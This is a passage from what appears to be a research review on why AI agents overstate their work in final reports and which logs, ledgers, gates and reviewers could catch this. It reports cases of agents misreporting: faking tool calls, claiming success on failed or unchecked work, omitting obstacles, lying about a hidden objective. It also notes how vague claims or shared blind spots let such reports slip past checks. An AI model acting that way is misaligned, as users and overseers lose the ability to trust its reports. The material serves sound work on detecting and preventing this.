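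Models that discuss their work may also conform to one another. In the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, the adviser gave no reasons, yet Gemma usually adopted the adviser's answer when they disagreed and Gemma's own answer was hidden. One agent's confident mistake could spread through a group similarly, as errors did in the police teams' discussions. If all the agents then agree, a user may mistake one opinion for several. The police studies suggest having each agent record its findings before it reads the others'. Because Gemma was less likely to change an answer it could see, this record might also protect the agents from bad advice, though it could make them slower to accept good advice.

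A lead agent that sees only a subagent's summary, as in the delegation runs in OverclaimBench, is less able to check the subagent's claims than a reviewer with the transcript. Its situation is similar to that of the witnesses who heard about details from a video they had not seen. The lead agent could reopen some of the files or ask for the subagent's tool results, but neither happens automatically.

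### What stands in for reputation

People also limit false reports by remembering who made them. Even monkeys stop responding to alarm calls from an individual that has given a series of false alarms. Sperber and colleagues point out that misleading someone can benefit a person once but harms them if the two will keep dealing with each other. Kourken Michaelian has questioned their account of vigilance, and Sperber defends it in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (2013).

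Reputation gives people a reason to check a claim before they make it, though it cannot deter them from saying something false that they firmly believe. Listeners can also use reputation to decide whom to doubt, and their trust can vary with the topic and the speaker's interests. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom people can generally trust about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

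An agent that keeps no memory between tasks cannot learn from being caught overclaiming. If a user discovers an overclaim on Monday, the same model starts Tuesday's task with no record of it. A saved note could carry the correction into later tasks, but the agent would have to load the note and act on it, which agents often fail to do with other memories.

Training is the closest substitute for the effect of reputation on a speaker, because a penalty for false reports can change how the model behaves in all its later tasks. But if the grader sees only the report, training rewards the model for sounding trustworthy, whether or not the report is true.

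Users and companies can remember an agent's false reports even when the agent does not. A published error rate gives a model something like a reputation, and the differences between models in OverclaimBench were large enough to be useful. But such a rate is a poor guide to other kinds of work, and it may no longer apply when the developer releases a new version. A company could also keep its own record of how often each model's reports proved false on each type of task.

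Gemma followed the adviser more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher, so models can use a track record if they are given one. But the accuracy figures were invented, and Gemma had no way to know that. It had answered about three quarters of the questions correctly at first, and when its first answer was hidden, it switched in 85% of disagreements. It must therefore have replaced a right answer with a wrong one in at least 60% of disagreements. A lead agent that weighs its subagents' claims by their past accuracy could be misled in the same way, unless someone had calculated that accuracy by checking the subagents' earlier reports against their transcripts.

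## Which checks can be built into an agent

Developers could strengthen all six checks, though much more easily where the agent's work already leaves a record.

| Check | What does the work in people | What agents have now | What developers could add | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the causes of one's own actions | Partial knowledge of one's intentions, filled out with guesses | Reasons written in the context, and a weak ability to detect unusual internal states | A note of each choice made at the time, training to admit faults, and measurement of the model's internals | Confirmation that a stated reason was the cause |
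| Reality monitoring | Judging a memory's source from its detail and traces of mental work | Role labels, which summaries and saved notes often lose | Source labels that software carries into every summary | Knowing whether a correctly labelled source was right |
| Reality filtering | A fast signal that a memory does not apply now | Dates in some memory systems, which models often ignore | Dates and version numbers, with software marking outdated results | Changes that nobody recorded |
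| Noticing evidence against one's own report | Comparing what one expected with what happened | Tool results in the context, but no required comparison | Tools that state failure, ledgers that link claims to actions, and software that blocks unsupported claims | Errors in material that the agent read but misunderstood |
| Recognising one's own choices and words | Comparing an outcome with a trace of the original choice | Role labels, and a limited ability to recognise inserted text | A log, which the model cannot edit, of who produced each message | Recognition when the log is missing or wrong |
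| Correction by other people | Listeners with evidence of their own, who remember past errors | Users and reviewing models, which often see only the report | Reviewers that inspect the result and the log | Reviewers without the agent's blind spots |

### A log the model cannot edit

Scaffolds already record tool calls, but an agent working from a summary often cannot consult the full record. According to InfoQ (2026), an experimental feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes from one context to the next and search its earlier contexts. The agent can then look up a tool result that a summary left out. However, InfoQ describes nothing that forces the agent to look, and the model still writes the notes itself.

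The log also has to come from software the agent does not control, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident faked tool calls in their own transcripts. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) treats who wrote each record as part of what makes a claim checkable. The writer may be the agent or a gateway, which is software that an action has to pass through to take effect. A gateway's record of sent emails is better evidence than the agent's, because the gateway sends the emails.

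The same work borrows a distinction from financial auditing between occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, and completeness, meaning that the log recorded every event. The claim that every email the agent sent outside a firm in March followed a certain policy can be refuted by one email that broke the policy, but supporting it requires evidence that the log captured all those emails. Similarly, a single tool result can show that the agent opened a file, but only a complete log can prove that it did not. A log with gaps would produce false alarms about files the agent had read.

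*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside Codex and records its sessions. Codex notifies the program before and after tool calls, but these notices may miss some kinds of tool use, so the program also copies the whole transcript unchanged. It lists any entries it cannot interpret instead of dropping them.

### Labels and dates that survive a summary

A complete log does little for an agent whose context contains only an unlabelled summary. One remedy is to have the model write the summary's prose while ordinary software copies the facts about each statement, such as who produced it, when, and from which tool call. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a scaffold that handles tool results in roughly this way. Fixed code stores each returned record and formats the stored records as text for the model, with no extra model call. In *Omni-Decision* (2026), a separate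 critic judges whether a tool result is sufficient evidence before it is stored, and only one rule-based program can write to the stored record. This should prevent a guess from being recorded as an observation just because the agent repeats it.

Condensed records lose many identifiers without such protection. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) compared three ways of condensing transcripts for auditors and measured how many identifiers survived next to a mention of the action they belonged to. The share was 30% in an untrained model's records, 57% in a fine-tuned model's, and 71% in a narrative format. The narrative format kept another 7% elsewhere in the record, where a reader could no longer tell which action they belonged to.

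The same study removed one section at a time from the fine-tuned model's records. Without the list of actions, the auditing score fell from 0.901 to 0.685. Without the prose summary, it was 0.907, so the summary had no measurable benefit. These audits checked whether agents had followed policies. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether better labels in summaries reduce false final reports.

Labels should also mark which claims came from a subagent. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. If such a claim kept the label "reported by a subagent", the lead agent or the user could at least see that it needed checking.

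A date is sometimes too coarse to show which version of the code a result belongs to. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) classified 339 claims from real conversations between developers and coding agents that the agents' records contradicted or did not support. In one case, an agent sent out a fix for a live service and reported that it was "deployed and healthy." The healthy result was real, but it came from the previous version, and the new one had not yet started. Twelve of the 339 claims attributed work or results to the wrong version. To catch such errors, the scaffold would have to attach a version number to every test result and mark the result as outdated as soon as the code changed.

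### Tools that state failure outright

Models report a failure far more reliably when the tool's status is "error". Developers can therefore put a small program between the tool and the model to turn empty, redacted or cut-off results into explicit errors.

Agents can also filter out evidence of their own failures. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent ran a program that checks code for mistakes, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked." The remaining line gave the number of files and the time taken. The agent reported "All clean," and a later check found a formatting error. Command-line programs normally return a status code indicating success or failure along with their text, but filtering the text can replace that code with the filter's own. A scaffold that always showed the model the original status code would remove this source of error.

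The intermediate program needs criteria for recognizing a usable result. These are easy to write for a bank balance but hard to write for a web search, which can return ten readable pages on the wrong subject.

### Ledgers that tie claims to actions

A ledger here is a structured record of which evidence supports which claim. Kim and colleagues built one for human reviewers. Fixed code first extracts every message, tool call and result from the transcript. A language model then groups related entries, such as a command and its output, and adds links with labels such as "produces," "checked by" and "supports." A reviewer can start at a claim in the final report and follow the links back to the original entries.

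Kim and colleagues demonstrated the ledger on an agent that added a function to NetworkX, a Python library. After the function passed its tests, the agent checked how similar functions dealt with missing data, added a safeguard, and ran a second test. The agent mentioned one passing run in its final message, while the ledger showed which test had covered which behaviour. Neither this demonstration nor a second one measured how often the ledger's links between claims and tests are right. A model infers these links, so it could invent a plausible connection between a claim and an unrelated test. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the ledger as an aid to review and keep the original entries visible beside it.

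In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave the agent itself a ledger. They collected 215 search questions whose answers had to satisfy at least three separate conditions. They called an answer underverified if the agent settled on it while some condition lacked evidence or was contradicted by it, even if the answer was correct. In their LiveLedger, a language model updates a list after every step to show which conditions the search results support, refute or leave open, and the agent reads the list before its next step.

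| Agent | Underverified, no ledger | Underverified, with ledger | Correct, no ledger | Correct, with ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 49.8% | 39.1% | 50.7% |
| ReAct with gpt-oss-20b | 62.8% | 57.7% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.1% | 51.4% | 56.7% | 58.9% |

Only the first agent improved greatly, and most of its drop in underverified answers may not have been due to the ledger, because forcing the same agent to keep searching also brought the rate down to 52.9%. Forced searching took about 27 extra turns, though, and raised accuracy only to 41.3%, while the ledger made searches shorter. With the 20-billion-parameter model, the ledger reduced early exits but increased the number of conditions that the agent declared satisfied without evidence.

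### A reviewer that inspects the result

Of the 339 claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 235 overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes when the agent had made real edits and the tests had passed. In one case, a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request (a proposed change that others can review before it joins the main code). The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the pull request had not changed. A reviewer who read the report or skimmed the log would have thought the update had succeeded, but opening the pull request would have shown the problem at once.

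*StructAgent* (2026) builds this kind of inspection into the scaffold. In one task, the agent had to fill in 21 spreadsheet cells with the host cities of three conferences from 2013 to 2019. When the agent declared the task finished, an auditor checked the spreadsheet, found only 8 cities, and kept the task open. It accepted the claim once all 21 were there. An agent without the auditor left many cells blank and pasted a search query into another.

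*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) turns the idea into a general rule for agents that use online services. The agent does the work but has no authority to declare it complete. A separate check tests whether the requested state, such as a confirmed booking, exists by the deadline.

A reviewer cannot check claims about how an agent worked by inspecting only the result. For example, a table of findings may contain a plausible entry for a file that the agent never opened. The reviewer also needs the log, and the reviewer's success depends heavily on what it looks for. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 ordinary work reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They then used GPT-6 Astra to build FaithDetector, which receives the report, the record of the work before it, and a guide to the kinds of false claim they had found. For comparison, they gave the same model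 the same material and just asked it to find any unfaithful claims.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 2.2% |
| Same model, general question | 59.7% | 4.2% |

People who received a general warning about errors did not detect more swapped choices either, perhaps for the same reason. The detector's figures may be somewhat too high, because the same researchers defined the error types, labelled the claims and wrote the guide, so some of the agreement reflects shared rules. In at least one disagreement, the detector was stricter than the researchers. A report stated that an installation command had created a file. The researchers accepted the claim because the file had not existed before and the command had succeeded, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked for the file afterwards.

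A reviewing model may also miss the same errors that the agent misses. These figures don't show how well a detector built from one company's model would catch the errors that model tends to make.

### Instructions to disclose obstacles

The easiest check to add is a sentence in the agent's instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reported that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception," which implies intent. Because an instruction adds no facts about the task, the success of the instructions suggests that the models often already had the information they needed to report the obstacle. It does not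 show whether they had been hiding the obstacle or had merely left it out of a report that usually has no place for it.

How well an instruction works depends on the model. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment with visibly failed tasks, a general instruction to be transparent reduced Claude Sonnet 5's rate of false success reports from 34.0% to 3.0%, but reduced Nemotron Super 3's only from 26.5% to 20.5%. With their format of separate required fields, no model's rate exceeded 2.0%. The instructions for that format were also worded differently, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the fields.

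A disclosure has to be specific to be useful. *MExAS* (2026), a study of agents that search large collections for every matching document, examined the final messages of 300 runs. Only 16 of the 200 Codex runs acknowledged that the search might be incomplete, compared with 72 of the 100 Claude Opus 5.5 runs. One of those 16 Codex runs stated that it had individually reviewed only 6,150 of 145,478 records. Software can check that number, and a user can decide whether it is enough. A remark that some documents may have been missed is true of almost any search, so an agent that added it to every report would score perfectly on disclosure without giving users a useful warning.

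### Training models to admit faults

Training could make agents admit what they have done wrong by habit, without relying on each developer's instructions. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training models to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them when asked. It then tests the models on a different task, in which the instructions tell them to pursue a hidden objective alongside the user's and to avoid being caught. When questioned, the trained models usually confessed, while the untrained model lied. Questioning detected the hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98 for the trained models and 0 for the untrained one. F1 combines the share of hidden objectives detected with the share of detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1, so 0.98 also rules out frequent false confessions in this test.

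The result is encouraging because the training carried over from trivia to agents' tasks. But it concerns lying, and the model only had to stop concealing an objective that was already in its instructions. A confabulating agent first has to discover that its report is wrong. If a summary has left out the fact that nine files remain unopened, training the agent to confess won't help it report the omission. The models also confessed under questioning, so a scaffold that relied on this training would have to question the agent before the user read the report.

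Agents may also need separate training to admit that they skipped work, since OpenAI's training on impossible tasks did not stop its later models from misreporting incomplete reviews.

### An agent that opens 31 of 40 files

Suppose a user asks an agent to review the 40 files of a billing program, find out why some customers pay twice, and save a table of findings in a shared folder. The agent opens 31 files in alphabetical order. It runs the program's tests, which pass, and then edits one of the files. It also runs a security scan, which fails internally and returns an empty list with the status "ok." When the context fills up, the scaffold replaces the conversation with a summary that includes the line "billing files reviewed." The agent then writes its report.

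| Claim in the report | What happened | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| "I reviewed all 40 files." | The agent opened 31. | The log, compared with the list of files |
| "All tests pass." | They passed before the last edit. | Test results tied to a version of the code |
| "The retry code causes the double charges." | The agent wrote that this was "probably" the cause and never tested it. | A label marking the statement as the agent's inference |
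| "As you asked, I ranked the findings by cost." | The agent proposed the ranking itself. | A log of who wrote each message |
| "The security scan found no problems." | The scan failed. | A tool that returns an explicit error |
| "The table is in the shared folder." | The agent saved it in a temporary folder. | A reviewer that opens the shared folder |
| "I read the shared code first, because errors there spread furthest." | The agent read the files alphabetically. | The log, for the order of reading only |

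To check the opening claim, software lists the 40 files when the task starts, then searches the tool results for text from each file and reports the nine for which it finds none. It has to search for the files' contents because an ordinary directory listing contains all 40 names. OverclaimBench requires only one matching line per file, which is a low bar for the word "reviewed." Smyth and colleagues found that in 17.8% of the runs that met this bar for every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines. A stricter program could count the lines read, but that wouldn't show whether the agent understood them.

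The claim about the retry code needs a different correction, because it may be true. The label means only that the agent never tested it, so the report should say "probably" again. In 25 of the 339 claims that Yang and colleagues classified, an agent also presented a cause as established without the observations needed to isolate it. One agent blamed a particular audio component for a silent player, though the fault could have been elsewhere in the same chain. Software can check whether an agent ran a given test, but someone still has to judge which test would settle the question.

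### Actions leave records, reasons do not

The last claim in the example contains two statements, one about the order in which the agent read the files and one about its reason for that order. The log shows that the agent did not read the shared code first. Even if it had, the reason it gave could still be false, because it may have just followed the order of the files in an earlier list. The log would look the same whether that reason was true or false.

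An agent can act only by producing an output that the scaffold carries out, so every action passes through software that can record it. That software can't record the agent's reasons or intentions, including whether a false report was meant to deceive. Whatever made one output more likely than another happened inside the model, and the explanation in the agent's report is just another output.

Some claims fall between claims about actions and claims about motives. For example, "I double-checked the calculation" describes an action, but the agent may have performed it only in its written reasoning, or not at all. If the scaffold keeps that reasoning, software can look for the second calculation. Otherwise, the claim is as hard to check as a claim about a motive.

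The scaffold could require the agent to write down its reason before each important step. A program or a reviewer could compare the reason in the final report with the one it recorded, which would catch an explanation that the agent made up afterwards. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since an agent can write down a respectable reason for something it was going to do anyway.

Going further requires either introspection or measurement. Introspection is not yet reliable enough. In the concept injection experiments, models could often detect that something was unusual but could not identify it, which an explanation would require. A developer could instead measure the agent's behaviour from outside by restarting it many times from the same point, telling it in half of the runs that the program has no shared code, and checking whether the order of reading changes. This shows what the agent's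 choices generally depend on, but it may not explain a particular run, especially if a random draw decided it.

Researchers can also intervene inside the model. When G. and Lindsey swapped the stored results that carried Llama's choice of topic, the model changed its answer about whether the words were its own. This is much stronger evidence of a cause than anything the model writes. But they studied a single choice of topic, in a model whose internals are open to anyone. Users of a commercial agent can't access its internals, and its developer would have to identify an intention that formed over hundreds of steps.

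Until such methods work on real tasks, a scaffold can at least put software-checked claims in one part of the report and the agent's reasons in another, marked as an unverified reconstruction.

### When a complete record is ignored

A sceptic could object that better records will change little. The agents in OverclaimBench already had a transcript that contradicted them, just as HW had an interviewer who told him how long he had been married. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) supports the objection with a study of agents that keep querying a search tool after judging its results useless. Neither telling the agents the stopping rule nor showing them a running count of useless results solved the problem. When the researchers doubled the number of permitted steps, agents that knew their limit answered at the sixteenth step instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many calls to the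 failing tool and had no more success.

If the agent cannot be relied on to make the comparison, software can make it and refuse to let the agent finish until the result is satisfactory. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, built a scaffold that does this in four steps:

1. Before the run, a contract that the agent cannot edit lists every part of the answer, the people or things and dates it must cover, and the calculations allowed.
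2. During the run, the scaffold files a receipt for each tool call, with its source, its result and whether it succeeded.
3. To finish, the agent submits a certificate that names the receipts and the calculation behind each part of its answer.
4. A program confirms that the receipts exist, succeeded and cover the right subject and dates, then repeats the calculation. If anything fails, the agent has to continue, and it receives the reason.

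Liu compared this gate with an existing controller and with a language model that read the whole transcript. Some runs began at a point where the agent did not yet have enough evidence to finish, and others where it did:

| What decides whether the agent may stop | Stopped without support | Wrongly kept going when ready |
|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 40 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| Model reading the full transcript | 18 of 66 | 21 of 66 |
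| Liu's gate | 0 of 66 | 0 of 66 |

Agents under the gate still reached a supported answer in 97 of 132 runs, compared with 92 under the controller and 64 under the model reviewer, so the gate did not achieve its result by blocking everything. With the gate, each run took about one extra turn and cost about a quarter of a cent more.

However, the tasks suited the method because they were artificial exercises, such as looking up, adding or ranking values, whose answers fit into slots that a contract can list in advance. Liu also designed most of the faults around things the gate checks. With three other kinds of fault, the gate still let none of 18 unready runs stop early, compared with 6 of 18 under the controller. But the gate will approve a false answer if the contract omits a requirement or the software that files the receipts falsifies them.

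A report on a code review contains many sentences that no contract covers. The agent could also get past the gate by being vague, since "I reviewed the billing code" contains no number for the program to compare. Or it could leave a gap unmentioned, as many agents did in OverclaimBench.

A simpler way to enforce accurate claims about coverage is to have the scaffold make them instead of the model. The scaffold can count the files the agent opened and attach a line to every report, such as "Opened 31 of 40 files," followed by the names of the other nine. The agent may still write that it reviewed everything, but the user will see the count next to that claim.

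## How to test whether an added check works

A line such as "Opened 31 of 40 files" gives the user accurate information, but it may not make the rest of the report more accurate. A developer can test whether this or any other check reduces false reports in six steps:

1. Plant errors in known places.
2. Include untouched cases and count the false alarms on them.
3. Record separately whether the agent can detect each error and whether its report mentions it.
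4. Remove the check and see whether the errors return.
5. Try kinds of error that played no part in designing or training the check.
6. Compare the results with ordinary use.

### Planted errors and untouched cases

In ordinary work, nobody knows how many false reports a check has missed, so nobody can calculate the share it catches. Developers can calculate that share by planting a known number of errors. To test an agent, the developer could copy a run in which it opened all 40 billing files, delete every trace of nine of them from the copy, and ask for a new report. To test a reviewer, the developer could take an accurate report that the agent opened only 31 files and change the number to 40.

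*From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a test of this kind with 553 faults planted in research claims. A program that checked the claims against recorded evidence found all 553. A language model acting as judge found 342, and a version that could use a calculator found 319, partly because it failed to finish some cases. When the researchers ran each case five times, the judge without the calculator gave the same verdict every time on only 396 of 504 sets of evidence. A developer who runs each case once may therefore credit a check for faults it caught by chance.

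The untouched cases should go through the same handling as the planted ones. If the developer restarts and edits only the planted runs, the check may respond to signs of editing, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when it noticed hidden tags in messages from another model. There also have to be enough of them. A check that raises no false alarm in n untouched cases may still have a false alarm rate as high as

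highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at the usual 95% level of confidence. For 100 cases this is about 3%, and a developer who wants to rule out a rate above 1% needs about 300.

A false alarm rate also applies only to the wording and material that produced it. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the concept injection experiment with models that can read images. The researchers asked each model what it saw, whether someone had injected a thought, and what the thought was. Gemma-3-27B wrongly reported an injected thought in 3 of 972 trials without an injection. With paraphrased instructions, it did so for 93% of pictures of objects, giving associations such as "loyalty" for a dog.

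### The bias towards "yes"

Asking a model whether something has gone wrong can produce a high hit rate for a trivial reason. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (*Detecting the Disturbance*, 2025) injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, while it read a sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought. After they corrected for the model's usual preference for answering "no," it appeared to be right up to 97.3% of the time.

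They then repeated the injections but asked unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model's preference for "yes" rose by almost the same amount, so the injection had made it more likely to say yes to any question. In the condition with the highest score, the preference rose by 3.19 units for the question about the injection and 3.22 for the unrelated questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases had a correlation of 0.999.

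Other questions showed that the model did have some access to the injections. When asked which of ten sentences had received one, it answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. A general tendency to say yes can't help with either question. Both abilities disappeared when the researchers made the injection in later layers.

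The bias does not explain every earlier result. Macar and colleagues subtracted the internal pattern for one concept from the pattern for another, then injected the difference and its exact opposite. Among pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well, both injections led it to report a thought in 23.3% of cases. If detection depended only on how far an injection pushed the model along a single "yes" direction, opposite injections could not both succeed.

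Unrelated questions are a fair comparison only if the model is about as unsure of their answers as it is of the answers to the test questions. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injections hardly affected answers to factual questions with obvious answers. But on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injections raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points, compared with up to 39.1 points on questions about the injection itself.

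An agent that has learned to sound contrite might answer "yes" whenever someone asks if it left any files unopened, so the developer should ask it to name the files and then compare its list with the log. Some runs should have no unopened files, and the question should allow the answer "none." Otherwise the agent can infer from the question that something is missing, and the test cannot measure false alarms.

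### Errors that the agent can detect but does not report

When a final report leaves out an error, the agent may have failed to detect it or may have detected it without reporting it. These failures need different remedies. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found a way to tell similar failures apart in Gemma. Gemma never reported an injection when their form placed the question about injected thoughts before the one about what it saw. They then added an internal pattern that made it more likely to answer "yes." With this pattern, Gemma reported an injection in 80% of trials and gave the right concept, without also claiming to see it, in 38.7%. The pattern contained no information about the concept, so the model must have had that information already.

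With a different introduction, the same push raised reports of an injection to 39%, but the model named the right concept as a thought in only 2.7% of trials. In 49%, it claimed to see the concept in the image. In the first case, the information had not reached the answer, and in the second, the model had assigned it to the wrong source. With the researchers' standard instructions, the push also raised the false alarm rate to 83%.

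A developer without access to a model's internals can copy the run after the agent has written its report and, in the copy, ask the agent neutrally which files it did not open. If the agent names the nine files, it can make the comparison, and a required field in the report might be enough to prompt it. If the agent can't name them, it needs a better record. A correct answer does not prove that the agent noticed the gap while writing, since some models seem to compare their words with their intentions only when someone asks.

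The test should also include the kind of text that users will read. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected an absent object into Gemma's processing of photographs, 87% of its captions mentioned the object. But Gemma answered yes for 12% to 19% of photographs when asked directly whether the object was there, compared with 7% without an injection. An agent might likewise answer a direct question about its work correctly and still write a false report.

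### Removing the check

False reports may become rarer after a developer adds a check because the model was updated in the same week, or only because the check gave the agent more turns. To separate these explanations, the developer can run the same tasks with the check, without it, and with it again. Another group of runs should get a dummy check that takes as many turns but compares nothing. In the search experiment with LiveLedger, simply forcing one agent to keep searching produced most of the drop in underverified answers.

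Removal can also show what a check depends on. When Wu deleted models' reasons from the context, some models lost most of their ability to reject a false choice. If an agent makes errors more often after a check is removed than it did before the check was added, it has probably come to rely on the check. A check that comes only from training can't be switched off, so the developer has to compare the model with a version from before that training.

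The comparison should measure more than the error the check targets. Feedback made Llama 3.3 better at judging the source of words but made its confidence misleading, which a test of accuracy alone would have missed.

If removing the check makes no difference, the test may be too insensitive to show one. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) guards against this by also running its test of self-reports on a method known to work, which trains models to detect injections. The test produced a d' of 5.15, close to perfect separation. For an agent, the developer could include errors so obvious that any working check would catch them. If the score doesn't improve even on those errors, the test is at fault.

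### Errors that the designers did not think of

A check can get a perfect score because the same people designed the check and the errors. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a detector that caught all 50 failures planted in agents' work and raised no false alarms in 207 other cases. But the failures were planted by withholding exactly the tools that the detector's rules looked for, so the detector caught them "by construction," in the paper's words.

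Someone who did not design the check should therefore write some of the errors. In *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026), an outside reader specified ten faults in software for agents, and a certified set of tests caught five. Three of the missed faults were never triggered because no test used the relevant part of the software. The other two changed something inside the program that no test checked. Catching the three untriggered faults requires new test cases, but a developer can't tell from the score alone how many misses are of that kind.

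Unfamiliar errors are not always harder to find. In the test with 553 faults, the judge without the calculator found 63% of the faults that the developers had kept aside and 60% of those they had used during development. It may have done no worse on new faults because it had no rules built around particular ones. Testing on unfamiliar errors matters more for a trained check, because training can be very narrow. When Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim trained models to recognise planted text, the training did not carry over even to a differently worded question.

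Tests of explanations have the same weakness. The hint test can show that an explanation leaves out the planted hint, but not that it leaves out something the tester never thought of. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require the tester to guess what might be missing. The model answers a case and explains its answer, then writes other cases that fit the explanation and answers those. If the explanation is sufficient, meaning it contains enough to account for the answer, the new answers should match the original one.

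For example, a model might refuse a loan "because the applicant's income is low." If it then invents other low-income applicants and approves many of them, its explanation is incomplete.

The result depends on which other cases the model considers. Low income may seem a sufficient reason for refusal if nearly every low-income applicant in the set also has large debts, but it may not if many of them have no debts. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the explanation does not completely determine the answer. Even when they let the model write its own cases, which favours the model, its explanations were generally insufficient, and larger models did little better.

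*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) seems to contradict this, because scores in it rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. But the models had to edit a text so that their own answer would change, and a model can find one such edit without being able to state everything its answer depends on. Readers therefore can't learn much from a claim that an agent's explanations are faithful unless they know which test was used.

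### Models that recognise a test

An agent may write careful reports only when it recognises a test. Or it may become careless if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six models also represented the difference internally.

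A model that can recognise a test may not act on that knowledge. According to a review in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the two abilities vary independently, and models that say they are being tested mostly behave as they would have anyway. The review also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation. A developer therefore has to measure both whether the model can recognise the test and whether doing so changes its behaviour.

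One way to test a check is to plant errors in copies of real tasks and ask the model which runs are tests. If it can't tell the altered runs from untouched ones, a difference in its behaviour is unlikely to come from recognising the test. The untouched runs should come from the same family of models as the agent, because Li and colleagues found that which model had written a transcript affected how much it looked like a test. They also found that Claude's transcripts looked most like ordinary use to every family of judges.

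The developer also needs people to compare a sample of real reports with their logs by hand, including reports the check did not flag, because it may have missed false ones. If the check catches the planted errors but the hand comparison finds as many false reports as before, the planted errors probably don't resemble the ones the agent makes in ordinary work.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports, 100 of them false. A reviewer with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% flags 80 of the false reports and 45 of the 900 true ones. So 64% of the 125 warnings are correct, and the reviewer misses 20 false reports.

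The developer then sends the 875 unflagged reports to a second reviewer with the same two rates. If its errors are independent of the first reviewer's, it catches 16 of the remaining 20 and leaves 4. But if it has many of the same blind spots, it might catch only 5 and leave 15:

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer, independent | Second reviewer, similar blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports it receives | 100 | 20 | 20 |
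| False reports it catches | 80 | 16 | 5 |
| False reports still missed | 20 | 4 | 15 |
| True reports it flags | 45 | about 43 | about 43 |
| Share of its warnings that are right | 64% | 27% | 10% |

The last column assumes that the second reviewer's false alarms are independent of the first reviewer's, even though its misses are not. If it tends to flag the same true reports as the first reviewer, it will raise fewer new false alarms. Either way, most of the second reviewer's warnings are wrong, because the first has already removed the false reports that are easiest to catch.

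Language models' errors are far from independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

If two reviewers each miss a share m of the false reports and their misses have a correlation r, the share that both miss is

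m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m = 0.2 and r = 0.56, both reviewers miss about 13% of the false reports, so the second would also miss about 13 of the 20 that the first misses. This is a rough guide, because judging answers is a different task from checking reports.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues calculate how many independent judges a group of n is worth:

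effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

The average vote of ten smaller judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, was about as precise as that of 3.5 independent judges. This figure does not measure how many false reports the group would catch.

The best way to choose a more independent reviewer is unclear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but among the leading models in the newer study, whether two judges came from the same company made almost no difference. Errors were much less correlated between a leading model and a small downloadable one, at 0.07. But the small models were much less accurate, and a mixed group of 11 judges did slightly worse by majority vote than the three leading models alone. Even a different kind of software may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026)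 compared language models with another type of automatic judge and found that both made errors in the same places.

Ordinary programs can share faults too. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) planted faults in one of two programs that enforced the same rules on agents. Comparing the programs exposed 66% of the faults, because the two disagreed on at least one case. The comparison could not expose a fault in code that both used. The direct way to judge a second reviewer is therefore to give it the planted errors that the first one missed.

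### Whether two checks are separate

A developer who has fixed one check may wonder whether that has fixed another. Neuropsychologists approach similar questions by looking for a double dissociation, in which each of two abilities can fail while the other survives. For example, damage to Broca's area of the brain impairs speech production, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension, so the two abilities are at least partly separate. Finding only that production can fail alone would not be enough to show this, because production might just be the harder task and suffer first from any damage.

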